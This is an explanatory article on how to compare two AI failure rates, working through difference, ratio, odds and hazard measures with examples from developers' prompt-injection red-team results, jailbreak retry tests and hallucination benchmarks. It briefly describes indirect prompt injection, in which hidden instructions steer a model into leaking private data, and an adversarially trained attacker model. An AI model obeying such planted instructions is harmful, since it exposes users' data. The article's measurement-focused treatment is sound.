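# How to state a relative safety improvement when the metric is a failure rate

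## Two failure rates and the ways to compare them

A relative safety improvement is a claim that a new AI model does some unwanted thing less often than an older one, such as "twice as safe", "40% fewer errors" or "much more robust". Developers often make these claims when they release a model, either in the announcement or in the system card, a document that describes the developer's safety tests and their results. Each claim is based on two percentages, one per model. There are several standard ways to combine them into one number, and the results can differ greatly. For example, a writer could accurately describe one pair of figures that OpenAI published in September 2026 as a gain of 3.6 percentage points, a gain of 3.7% or a cut of 94%.

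### What a failure rate measures

To measure a failure rate, a developer collects a set of test cases, runs the model on them, and has a grader decide whether the model did the unwanted thing in each case. The grader can be a person but is usually another AI model. The failure rate, written p, is the number of failures divided by the number of cases. A model that fails on 21 cases in 10,000 has a failure rate of 0.21%.

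Failures are a subset of the cases, so p always lies between 0% and 100%. This holds only because each case either fails or doesn't. If the developer instead reported errors per answer, a model that averaged three errors would score 300%, and any formula that contains 1 − p would be meaningless because that term would be negative.

What AI developers call a failure rate is what some statisticians call a "risk", a word that appears in several of the medical names below. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) use "risk" for the probability that a person has the event, and try to reserve "rate" for how often events happen in a measured period of time. Their chapter, *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, is part of the handbook that the medical research organisation Cochrane publishes for people who review clinical trials.

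The success rate is 1 − p. Labs also publish it as accuracy, safe completion rate or defender success rate. Either rate can be calculated from the other, so both carry the same information. Developers mix the two conventions. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports success rates in its safety tables but, in its passage on factual errors, describes a cut of roughly 60% in error rates.

### A pair of rates from a real test

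An AI model that works with email, web pages or files reads a lot of text that strangers wrote. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that text, hoping the model will obey them, for instance by uploading private data to the attacker's server.

OpenAI tests for this with an AI attacker named GPT-Red. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company trained the attacker and a collection of defending models at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when it got a defender to fail, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Each environment specifies what GPT-Red controls (part of a file, the body of an email, a banner on a web page, or the output of a tool) and what counts as a successful attack, which makes it possible to count each attempt as a success or a failure.

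In September 2026 OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. In this test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), robustness to indirect prompt injection "climbed from 96.23% to 99.79%". Those are success rates, averaged over the queries that the defending model received. The failure rates follow by subtraction:

- older model: 100% − 96.23% = 3.77%
- GPT-6 Astra: 100% − 99.79% = 0.21%

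The older model is GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. OpenAI had reported Sol's result on the test as a failure rate, which an August addition to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of defender queries. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives Sol's rate as 3.77%, which is 100% minus 96.23%.

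Sol's failure rate, p0, is the baseline, and Astra's is p1. Out of 10,000 attacks on each model, 377 would get through against Sol and 21 against Astra. These rates are shares of attack attempts in OpenAI's own test environments, not the probability of a breach in production, as TechRepublic pointed out about the Sol figures.

### Subtracting one rate from the other

The percentage-point difference, which medical statisticians call the risk difference, is p1 − p0. For this pair it is 0.21% − 3.77% = −3.56 percentage points, where the minus sign means that the failure rate fell. Subtracting the success rates instead gives 99.79% − 96.23% = +3.56 percentage points, the same size with the opposite sign.

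The word "points" is necessary because "3.56% fewer failures" would mean that Sol's rate fell by 3.56% of its original value, from 3.77% to about 3.64%, a much smaller improvement. Out of 10,000 attacks, a drop of 3.56 points means 356 fewer succeed.

Doctors often use the reciprocal of the difference, ignoring its sign. This is the number needed to treat, the average number of patients who must get the treatment to prevent one bad outcome. Here it is 1 / 0.0356, or about 28, so replacing Sol with Astra prevents one successful attack in about every 28 attempts by GPT-Red.

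### Dividing one rate by the other

The failure ratio is p1 / p0. For this pair it is 0.21 / 3.77 = 0.056, so Astra failed about 5.6% as often as Sol. Medicine calls this the risk ratio or relative risk, and machine learning sometimes calls it the error-rate ratio. A value of 1 means no change, 0.5 means half the failure rate, and 0 means the new model never failed. The ratio is undefined if the baseline rate is zero.

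Most people see the failure ratio expressed as "percent fewer", which is 100% × (1 − p1 / p0) and is called relative risk reduction in medicine. With more digits, the ratio is 0.0557, which gives a reduction of 94.4% and would appear in a press release as "94% fewer".

A third wording inverts the ratio. Since 3.77 / 0.21 is about 18, Astra could be said to have "18 times fewer" failures. OpenAI used this form in July 2026 when it credited GPT-5.6 Sol with "6x fewer failures" on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, in which the user, rather than a third party, writes the hostile instructions. Six times fewer means a failure ratio of 1/6, or 83% fewer. All three wordings give the same information, though "18 times" probably sounds bigger than "94%". The multiple is also easy to state too precisely. OpenAI rounded Astra's rate to two decimals, so the unrounded rate could be anywhere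 from 0.205% to 0.215%, and the multiple anywhere from about 17.5 to 18.4. The published numbers therefore support only "about 18", even before accounting for chance.

The success ratio divides the success rates in the same way: (1 − p1) / (1 − p0). For this pair it is 0.9979 / 0.9623 = 1.037, so Astra withstood attacks 3.7% more often than Sol did. Machine learning researchers may call it the accuracy ratio. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) uses the medical name, survival ratio, and defines it as the risk ratio with the labels swapped, which means counting the people who did not have the event.

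The same 20,000 imagined attacks give a failure ratio of 21 / 377, or 0.056, and a success ratio of 9,979 / 9,623, or 1.037. The success ratio is not the reciprocal of the failure ratio, which is about 18, because the two ratios compare different counts. The success ratio also could not have been much higher. No model can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the maximum against this baseline is 1 / 0.9623, or 1.039.

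The 3.7% is easy to confuse with the 3.56 points from the subtraction. The two are close only because Sol's success rate was already near 100%, so dividing 3.56 by that rate barely changes it. If a writer rounds either figure to "a 4% gain", readers can't tell which one it was.

### Odds and log-odds

Odds are another way of writing a probability. If p is the failure rate, the odds of failure are p / (1 − p), the number of failures for each success. A failure rate of 50% gives odds of 1, and a rate of 95% gives odds of 19. When the failure rate is small, the odds nearly equal it. Higgins and colleagues give the example of odds of 0.1, which correspond to a probability of 0.091. Unlike a failure rate, odds have no upper limit.

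For the two OpenAI models the steps are:

- Sol: 0.0377 / 0.9623 = 0.0392, or one failure to about 25.5 successes
- Astra: 0.0021 / 0.9979 = 0.0021, or one failure to about 475 successes
- odds ratio: 0.0021 / 0.0392 = 0.054

The odds ratio is the new model's odds of failure divided by the old model's. Medicine uses the same name, and statisticians there still argue over whether to include it in reports to readers. It always equals the failure ratio divided by the success ratio, which here gives 0.0557 / 1.037 = 0.0537, almost the same as the failure ratio of 0.056. The two are close when both models nearly always succeed, because the success ratio is then close to 1.

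The log-odds difference, which medical statisticians call the log odds ratio, is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. For this pair it is ln(0.0537) = −2.92. Subtracting Sol's log-odds (−3.24) from Astra's (−6.16) gives the same number. A failure rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, lower rates have negative log-odds, and the log-odds approach minus infinity as the rate approaches 0%.

Analysts usually work with the logarithms of ratios, including the failure ratio, because averaging the ratios themselves can mislead. Higgins and colleagues give the example of a halving and a doubling, which should cancel. The average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which looks like a change for the worse if these are ratios of failures. The natural logarithms of 0.5 and 2 are −0.69 and +0.69, and their average is 0, the value for no change.

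### What each measure sounds like in a sentence

Suppose a writer had to describe the Astra result with one of these measures and nothing else.

| Measure | Value | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | −3.56 points | "Astra's failure rate is 3.56 percentage points lower than Sol's." |
| Failure ratio | 0.056 | "Astra fails 94% less often than Sol." |
| Success ratio | 1.037 | "Astra withstands attacks 3.7% more often than Sol." |
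| Odds ratio | 0.054 | "The odds that an attack succeeds are 95% lower with Astra than with Sol." |
| Log-odds difference | −2.92 | "The log-odds that an attack succeeds are 2.92 lower with Astra than with Sol." |

Every sentence in the table is true, but a reader who saw only the third would probably think Astra was a slight improvement, while a reader who saw only the second would think the problem was nearly gone. Almost nobody outside statistics would know how to interpret the last sentence.

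OpenAI used none of these comparisons in the system card, but printed both rates and called the improvement substantial. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), written for the wider public, is vaguer still. It describes Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol" and gives no figure. That description is compatible with every row of the table, and also with many much weaker results.

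### Getting back from a measure to the rates

Readers who have both rates can quickly compute every measure above. They can't recover the rates from any one measure, because infinitely many pairs of rates give the same value.

Higgins and colleagues illustrate that neither a risk ratio nor a difference shows the underlying rates on its own. A risk ratio of 0.75 fits both a fall from 80% to 60% and a fall from 4% to 3%. A difference of two percentage points could be a rise from 58% to 60% or a tripling from 1% to 3%.

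Colnet and colleagues give a medical example, using published data on drugs for high blood pressure and the risk of a stroke within five years. Without treatment, about 200 in 1,000 patients at moderate risk would have a stroke, compared with about 15 in 1,000 at mild risk. The risk ratio was 0.6 in both groups, so the drugs cut strokes by 40% in each. But that meant 80 fewer strokes per 1,000 patients in the moderate-risk group and 6 fewer in the mild-risk group. Doctors would have to treat 13 moderate-risk patients to prevent one stroke, compared with 167 mild-risk patients.

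An improvement "as large as Astra's on prompt injection" could mean that a model is barely better than its predecessor or that it rarely fails, depending on how the two failure rates are compared. Suppose a developer makes this claim about another safety test, on which the older model fails half the time. The new model fails about 46% of the time if the developer means an equal percentage-point difference, about 48% if it means an equal success ratio, about 5% if it means an equal odds ratio, and about 3% if it means an equal failure ratio.

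What rescues a reader is a second number. The baseline is the best one to have, since any measure together with p0 gives p1. Someone who knows that Sol failed 3.77% of the time and that Astra fails 94.4% less often can multiply 3.77% by 0.056 and recover 0.21%. Two different measures will also do. Write d for the percentage-point difference and r for the failure ratio. Since p1 = r × p0, the difference is d = r × p0 − p0, and rearranging gives

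p0 = d / (r − 1).

With d = −3.56 points and r = 0.0557, the baseline is −3.56 / −0.9443 = 3.77%. This calculation requires two independent measures. "94% fewer" and "18 times fewer" give the same information, as do an odds ratio and its logarithm, so neither pair is enough to calculate the baseline.

The size of the improvement also depends on which older model is the baseline. Sol's two smaller siblings, Terra and Luna, both did better than Sol on this test. TechRepublic reported that attacks succeeded 3.32% of the time against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Compared with Luna, Astra's improvement is 2.73 points, or 93% fewer failures. Switching the baseline from Sol to Luna makes only a small difference here, but Astra's own rate is 0.21% in both comparisons, so a sentence that doesn't name the older model omits half of the comparison.

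Before using any of these formulas, anyone writing such a claim has to define a failure and choose the denominator for the failure rate. The next step is to choose a measure. The writer then has to check whether the test can support the comparison and how much the ratio could vary by chance, and finally decide which other numbers to report with it.

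## Choosing what a failure is counted against

Before comparing two failure rates, a developer has to decide what to divide the failures by. For factual errors, the denominator could be the claims a model made, the answers it gave or the questions in the test. For attacks, it could be single attempts or whole series of attempts. The choice changes p0 and p1, and usually the ratio between them, even though neither model behaves differently. The failure ratio, the odds ratio and the other measures are all calculated from p0 and p1, so none of them can correct for this choice.

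### Claims or answers

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it measured how often the new models made factual errors in ordinary use. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the models answered prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing enabled. A grading model, which agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims, then checked each answer for minor and major errors. OpenAI compared gpt-5-main, the fast model that answers most questions, with GPT-4o, and the slower gpt-5-thinking with o3, an earlier reasoning model.

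The company calculated two failure rates. One is the share of factual claims that contain any error, minor or major. The other is the share of answers that contain at least one major error. A chart by OpenAI shows both, along with the average number of correct claims per answer:

| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
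| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The failure rate of gpt-5-main was 26% lower than GPT-4o's per claim (9.6 / 12.9 = 0.74) and 44% lower per answer (11.6 / 20.6 = 0.56). For gpt-5-thinking, the rate was 65% lower than o3's per claim and 78% lower per answer. OpenAI published all four percentages and said what each one counted, but anyone repeating the result in a headline could have picked either the per-claim or the per-answer figure.

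The two columns of error rates differ in their denominator and in their definition of a failure, which narrows from any error to only major errors. The published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from each change.

Answer length also matters, because an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to contain an error. A terser model therefore does better per answer even if each claim is no more reliable than before. Adding the wrong claims to the correct ones gives about 6.5 claims per answer for gpt-5-main and 7.8 for GPT-4o. From these totals, a reader can estimate that an average answer contains about 0.63 wrong claims for gpt-5-main and 1.01 for GPT-4o, a cut of 38%. This average isn't a failure rate, but "38% fewer factual errors" would be a fair description of the change. The same test of two models therefore supports 26%, 38% and 44%, depending on what is counted.

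Developers often leave unclear whether they are counting errors or measuring them as a share of claims. In the same system card, OpenAI wrote that gpt-5-thinking "makes over 5 times fewer factual errors" than o3 on public test prompts that ask for detailed answers. The figures behind this are shares of claims, though the wording suggests a count. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI advertised 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts. That model's system card uses the share of claims, so the 52.5% is probably a cut in that share. If it were a cut in the count, shorter answers could have produced part of it, and OpenAI also promised more concise answers in the announcement.

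Longer answers can make an improvement look smaller when failures are counted per answer rather than per claim. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per answer. The two figures also aren't fully comparable, since the 23% describes correct claims and the 3% describes answers with errors. Extra claims can cancel an improvement completely. If the share of false claims fell by 23% but answers contained 30% more claims, the average answer would contain about as many false claims as before, because 0.77 × 1.30 ≈ 1.00.

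Neither counting per claim nor counting per answer always gives the more flattering number, so readers can't simply adjust for the choice of unit. The reduction in errors was larger per answer for GPT-5 but larger per claim for GPT-5.4. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full answers were 18% less likely to contain any error.

The definition of a failed answer also changed. The GPT-5 system card and OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, count an answer as a failure only if it contains a major error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) counts an answer as a failure if it contains any factual error. Multiplying the answer-level ratios from successive releases to get the total improvement since GPT-4o would therefore mix two kinds of failure.

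The unit also changes how good a single model looks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that, with web search, 93.9% of GPT-5.2's answers and 91.2% of GPT-5.1's had no errors. The share of answers with errors therefore fell from 8.8% to 6.1%, or by about 30%. A note beside the result says that error rates per claim are far lower, because most answers contain many claims. The GPT-5.2 system card puts the rate per claim below 1% in each of five subject areas, including law and finance. The prompts may have differed, but under 1% of claims and about 6% of answers are both honest error rates for GPT-5.2.

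*GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (OpenAI, 2026) defines both rates, but its summary no longer specifies which one fell by roughly 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both may have fallen by about that much, but the two units gave quite different numbers in the comparisons for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

### Questions asked or questions answered

A model can also decline to answer. The tester then has to decide whether the unanswered question stays in the denominator.

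SimpleQA is a set of factual questions with short answers. OpenAI ran it without web access on gpt-5-thinking-mini and on the older o4-mini, the model it replaced. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company sorted the results into three outcomes:

| Out of 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| No answer | 1 | 52 |

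o4-mini answered 75% of the questions asked wrongly, and gpt-5-thinking-mini 26%, so the newer model gave 65% fewer wrong answers (a ratio of 0.35). When failures are counted per answer given, o4-mini was wrong 75 times out of 99 (76%) and gpt-5-thinking-mini 26 times out of 48 (54%). That failure rate fell by only about 28% (a ratio of 0.715).

Some tests use a third denominator, the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. The rate then measures how often the model gives a wrong answer to those questions instead of declining to answer. It is 75 out of 76 for o4-mini and 26 out of 78 for gpt-5-thinking-mini, a relative reduction of 66%.

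Accuracy equals the success rate only if the model answers every question. Here gpt-5-thinking-mini has an accuracy of 22%, although 74% of its responses contain no wrong answer. A writer who calculated the failure rate as 100% minus accuracy would get 78% for the new model and 76% for the old one, and would report a slight deterioration.

The 65% reduction means users would see far fewer false answers, but the newer model didn't know more. It got slightly fewer questions right, and the fall of 49 in wrong answers came from leaving 51 more questions unanswered. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer. OpenAI considers errors worse and argues that scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing. In its example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point by guessing and no chance by answering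 "I don't know", so over thousands of questions a model that guesses looks better. The company wants tests to penalize confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty.

Counting per question has the opposite weakness, since a model that declined every question would have an error rate of 0%. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-nano, a smaller model in the GPT-5 family, answered 11% of the questions correctly and 31% incorrectly, and left 58% unanswered. That is 59% fewer wrong answers per question than o4-mini gave. But when gpt-5-thinking-nano did answer, it was wrong 74% of the time (31 out of 42), about as often as o4-mini (76%). OpenAI didn't present these two models as a pair, but a developer with similar results could truthfully advertise the 59% reduction.

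Counting per answer given doesn't solve the problem either, because the two models are then scored on different questions. Presumably gpt-5-thinking-mini skipped many of the harder ones, while o4-mini attempted nearly all of them. That difference could account for part of the 28%.

Readers also need to be able to tell which denominator the developer used. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card includes unanswered questions in its SimpleQA rates, although its description of the benchmark as measuring "model accuracy for attempted answers" suggests that they were left out. The card's rates for gpt-5-thinking-mini are the same 22% and 26% as in the table, and these add up to 100% only with the 52% of questions that the model didn't answer.

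### One attempt or many

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training, and an attacker who fails once can usually try again. In one test in the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI therefore gives the attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them.

The effect on the ratio is easiest to see with invented numbers. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that the model withstands one attempt is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it withstands k of them in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is whatever remains:

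P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose an older model fails on 1% of single attempts and a newer one on 0.5%, a failure ratio of 0.50. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^100 = 63.4% for the older model and 1 − 0.995^100 = 39.4% for the newer one. The failure ratio is now 0.62, so the reported improvement falls from "50% fewer failures" to "38% fewer", although neither model has changed.

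| Attempts | Older model | Newer model | Failure ratio | Odds ratio | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 39.4% | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 99.3% | 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.50 |

With enough attempts almost any model fails, so the failure ratio approaches 1, while the odds ratio moves away from 1. After 1,000 attempts a writer could say that the newer model fails 0.7% less often, or that its odds of failure are 99% lower. A reader couldn't tell from either figure that each attempt is half as likely to succeed against the newer model.

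The hazard ratio in the last column does not move. To see why, take logarithms of the chance of withstanding all k attempts:

ln(1 − P) = k × ln(1 − p)

The quantity −ln(1 − p) is the hazard of one attempt. It is nearly equal to p when p is small (for 1% it is 0.01005), but unlike probabilities, hazards can be added. Ten attempts that each succeed 20% of the time don't give a 200% chance of success, but they do give ten times the hazard. Dividing the new model's hazard by the old one's gives the hazard ratio:

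ln(1 − P1) / ln(1 − P0) = [k × ln(1 − p1)] / [k × ln(1 − p0)] = ln(1 − p1) / ln(1 − p0)

The number of attempts, k, cancels, so the ratio is the same for one attempt as for a thousand. In the example it is 0.00501 / 0.01005 = 0.50. Medical researchers use the term "hazard ratio" to compare how quickly events happen in two groups of patients. Here the number of attempts takes the place of time.

This makes little difference while failures remain rare over the whole series. If k × p is well below 1 for both models, P is close to k × p, so the failure ratio is nearly the same as for one attempt, as the row for ten attempts shows.

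The same formula applies to the claims in an answer, since each one is another chance for an error, and it gives a rough check on the GPT-5 figures. GPT-4o made 7.8 claims per answer and got 12.9% of them wrong, so if errors were independent, about 66% of its answers would contain at least one. The same calculation gives about 48% for gpt-5-main. That would be 27% fewer answers with an error, close to the 26% reduction per claim, but OpenAI found 44% fewer answers with a major error. The larger reduction is probably because major errors fell by more than minor ones, or because gpt-5-main's errors were more concentrated in a few answers, rather than because OpenAI counted answers instead of claims.

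### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Real attempts often violate this assumption. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so attacks succeed early on the easy ones, and later attempts face the harder ones. Repeating an identical attack may add little if the model responds much the same way each time. Both effects make P grow more slowly than the formula implies. An attacker who learns from each refusal can make P grow faster.

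Results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 show how large the gap can be. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, while a 63% rate after 100 would imply an average chance of only 1% per attempt. If attackers exhaust the weak scenarios of two models at different speeds, the models' hazard ratio will change with k as well.

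Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on, against 1,810 selected indirect prompt injections. Within 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure ratio is 0.315, so Astra's rate was 69% lower. The hazard ratio is ln(0.915) / ln(0.73) = 0.28, which would mean a reduction of about 72% in the risk per attempt.

The 8.5% and 27.0% are averages over scenarios, so the hazard ratio is a fair summary per attempt only if all the scenarios are about equally hard. In that case, Sol's failure rate on a single attempt would be 1 − 0.73^(1/15), or 2.1%, and Astra's would be 0.59%. At the other extreme, each model might fail at the first attempt in some scenarios and never in the rest, and the single-attempt rates would be the same as the 15-attempt rates, 27.0% and 8.5%. The cut is around 70% in both cases. But if Sol's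 failures were evenly spread and Astra's were concentrated in a few scenarios where it always failed, Astra would fail about four times as often as Sol on a single attempt, and still do much better over 15. That pattern is unlikely, but it is consistent with the two averages. OpenAI's chart also shows the rates for one and ten attempts, so anyone who wants a comparison per attempt can use those instead of converting.

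The gap between this 69% and the 94% from OpenAI's own GPT-Red test must come mostly from differences in the attacks and scenarios, because the number of attempts appears to explain little of it. In the GPT-Red test, the success rates per query were 0.21% against Astra and 3.77% against Sol. By the formula, fifteen independent attempts at those rates would succeed 3.1% of the time against Astra and 44% against Sol, which is still 93% fewer.

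### Choosing and naming the unit

A good default is to count failures against something that the tester fixes and the model can't change, such as the prompts in the test or scenarios with a set number of attempts. A model's behaviour determines how many claims it makes and how many questions it answers, so rates with those denominators can shift for reasons unrelated to reliability. By this rule, questions asked are a better main unit than answers given, which are better than claims.

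The default rewards a model for doing less, so the developer should also report how much the model did. OpenAI's GPT-5 chart shows correct claims per answer beside the error rates, and on SimpleQA the share of questions answered correctly serves the same purpose. Some uses justify departing from the default. Someone who looks up single facts cares about the error rate per claim, while someone who forwards whole answers to a client cares whether they contain any mistake. For attacks, k should be roughly the number of attempts a real attacker would get, and the developer should report the single-attempt rate as well. The developer should choose the unit before seeing the results, because the GPT-5 figures alone would let it claim an improvement anywhere from 26% to 44%.

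The unit belongs next to the percentage. "78% fewer answers with a major factual error" is clearer than "78% fewer errors" because it specifies what was counted. For SimpleQA, accurate wording would be "65% fewer wrong answers per question asked, with 52% of questions left unanswered instead of 1%". For the Gray Swan result, it would be "a 69% lower chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over scenarios".

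## How each measure behaves as failures become rare

Once a developer has chosen a unit, each model has one failure rate, and the developer still has to choose how to compare the two rates. That choice matters more as models improve, because some measures barely change when failures are rare, however large the improvement.

Each row below has a different baseline failure rate, but the new model always fails half as often as the old one.

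| Failure rate, old → new | Percentage-point difference | Success ratio | Failure ratio | Hazard ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% → 20% | −20 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.437 | 0.375 |
| 10% → 5% | −5 | 1.056 | 0.5 | 0.487 | 0.474 |
| 1% → 0.5% | −0.5 | 1.005 | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.497 |
| 0.1% → 0.05% | −0.05 | 1.0005 | 0.5 | 0.4999 | 0.4997 |

The point difference shrinks in proportion to the baseline. The success ratio falls towards 1, while the odds ratio and the hazard ratio rise towards 0.5. Both "half as many failures" and "succeeds 0.05% more often" accurately describe the last row.

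Medical data show the same pattern. The blood-pressure drugs described earlier had a failure ratio of 0.6 in both risk groups. Colnet and colleagues calculate a success ratio of 1.10 for patients at moderate risk and 1.01 for those at mild risk. The odds ratios are 0.55 and 0.60, so the odds ratio matches the failure ratio only in the mild-risk group.

### The ceiling on the success ratio

A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the numerator of the success ratio is at most 1:

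(1 − p1) / (1 − p0) ≤ 1 / (1 − p0)

For the four baselines in the table, the maximum ratio of success rates is 1.67, 1.11, 1.01 and 1.001. A model can be "twice as accurate" as the baseline only if the baseline's success rate, 1 − p0, is 50% or less. At exactly 50%, the new model would have to be perfect. Wang (2022) gives the general version in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations*. From a starting probability of 50%, a ratio of probabilities can't exceed 2 and a difference can't exceed 50 points in either direction, but the odds ratio can take any value from zero upwards.

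The percentage-point difference has a ceiling too, since a failure rate can't fall by more than p0. Applying this difference or the success ratio to another baseline can produce impossible results. *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson, 2018) lists this shortcoming for both differences and ratios of probabilities. With the success ratio of 1.33 from the first row of the table, a model that succeeds 90% of the time would succeed 120% of the time. With the 20-point cut from the same row, its failure rate would fall from 10% to −10%, whereas halving the failure rate gives a possible result at any baseline.

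The ceiling also gives another way to read "percent fewer". The failure rate could fall by p0 at most, and it actually fell by p0 − p1. The share of the possible improvement that the new model achieved is

(p0 − p1) / p0 = 1 − p1 / p0

which is exactly the relative reduction in failures. GPT-6 Astra's gain of 3.56 points over GPT-5.6 Sol was 94% of the 3.77 points available.

A success ratio close to 1 is weak evidence that two good models are equally good. If both withstand more than 99% of attacks, the ratio can't be above 1.0101, even if one fails a hundred times as often as the other. Researchers who study health inequality have the same problem when they compare wealth groups within a country. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* calls low ratios at very high overall levels "a necessity, not an accomplishment", because the overall level can be that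 high only if every group's rate is high.

### Why the odds ratio approaches the failure ratio

Dividing the failure ratio by the success ratio gives

odds ratio = (p1 / p0) × (1 − p0) / (1 − p1)

For any improvement, the last factor is below 1 but no lower than 1 − p0. The odds ratio is therefore smaller than the failure ratio, by at most 10% of the failure ratio if the baseline is 10% and at most 1% if the baseline is 1%. *Doubly Robust Proximal Causal Inference under Confounded Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2022) gives a bound that also covers deteriorations: if both failure rates are below a small number δ, the failure ratio divided by the odds ratio lies between 1 − δ and 1 / (1 − δ).

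The gap between the failure ratio and the odds ratio, as a share of the failure ratio, is exactly (p0 − p1) / (1 − p1). When the new model rarely fails, this is almost the same as the percentage-point difference, p0 − p1. For Sol and Astra, the failure ratio is 0.056 and the odds ratio is 0.054, a gap of 3.6%. For a cut from 40% to 20%, the gap is 25%, and someone who mistook the odds ratio for the failure ratio would report 62.5% fewer failures instead of 50%.

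Statisticians often use 10% as the cutoff below which an odds ratio can stand in for a ratio of probabilities, as Tsubota and Beppu (2025), in *Improved Risk Ratio Approximation by Complementary Log-Log Models*, point out. They also prove that the hazard ratio, which they call the complementary log ratio, is always the closer of the two to the failure ratio. Writing the odds and the hazard as series shows why:

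- odds: p / (1 − p) = p + p² + p³ + …
- hazard: −ln(1 − p) = p + p²/2 + p³/3 + …

The odds and the hazard are both larger than p, and proportionally more so when p is large. The older model has the larger p, so its figure is inflated more than the new model's, which makes the improvement look bigger. For small p, the hazard exceeds p by about half as much as the odds do. Even in the first row of the halving table, where p is not small, the hazard ratio of 0.437 is about midway between the odds ratio of 0.375 and the failure rate ratio of 0.5.

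### The failure ratio on an easier test

The failure ratio stays at 0.5 in the halving table only because the failure rate is halved in every row. On real tests, the ratio tends to change as failures become rarer, even if the difference in ability between the two models stays the same.

Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, explains the tendency with an exam taken by two groups. At a high pass mark, 20% of the first group and 37% of the second fail. If the examiners lower the pass mark until only 5% of the first group fail, about 13% of the second group will fail, assuming normally distributed scores. The groups' abilities have not changed, but the second group used to fail 1.85 times as often as the first and now fails 2.60 times as often. Meanwhile, the ratio of pass rates has fallen from 1.27 to 1.09, and the gap has fallen from 17 percentage points to 8.

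If the weaker group is an old model and the stronger group a new one, the developer could advertise 46% fewer failures on the hard test and 62% fewer on the easy one. On a test so easy that the new model fails 0.1% of the time, the same calculation gives the old model a failure rate of about 0.5%, so the developer could claim 80% fewer failures. The odds ratio also falls, from 0.43 on the hard test to 0.35 on the easy one. A large relative cut is therefore less impressive on an easy test than on a hard one.

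Ratios tend to be larger when failures are rarer, but there are exceptions. In Kazakhstan, child mortality was fairly low, at 48 deaths per 1,000, yet the ratio between wealth groups was only 1.01, according to *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*. AI failures may also be too clustered to follow a smooth curve. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 variants of each of several grade-school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, about 82% of the failures of OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b were on variants containing the fraction 2/7. Making that test easier could change the ratio a lot or not at all, depending on whether the test still included 2/7.

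### Counting in nines

Engineers often describe reliability in nines, where 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine means a tenth as many failures.

| Success rate | Percentage-point difference in failures | Failure ratio | Log-odds difference | Failures prevented per million cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% → 99% | −9 | 0.1 | −2.40 | 90,000 |
| 99% → 99.9% | −0.9 | 0.1 | −2.31 | 9,000 |
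| 99.9% → 99.99% | −0.09 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 900 |

The log-odds difference approaches −2.30, the natural logarithm of 0.1, so the three steps would look almost the same height on a chart with a log-odds axis. This does not mean that they were equally hard to achieve or that they are worth the same.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress is a "march of nines" and that "every single nine is the same amount of work". He said Tesla achieved two or three nines in those five years.

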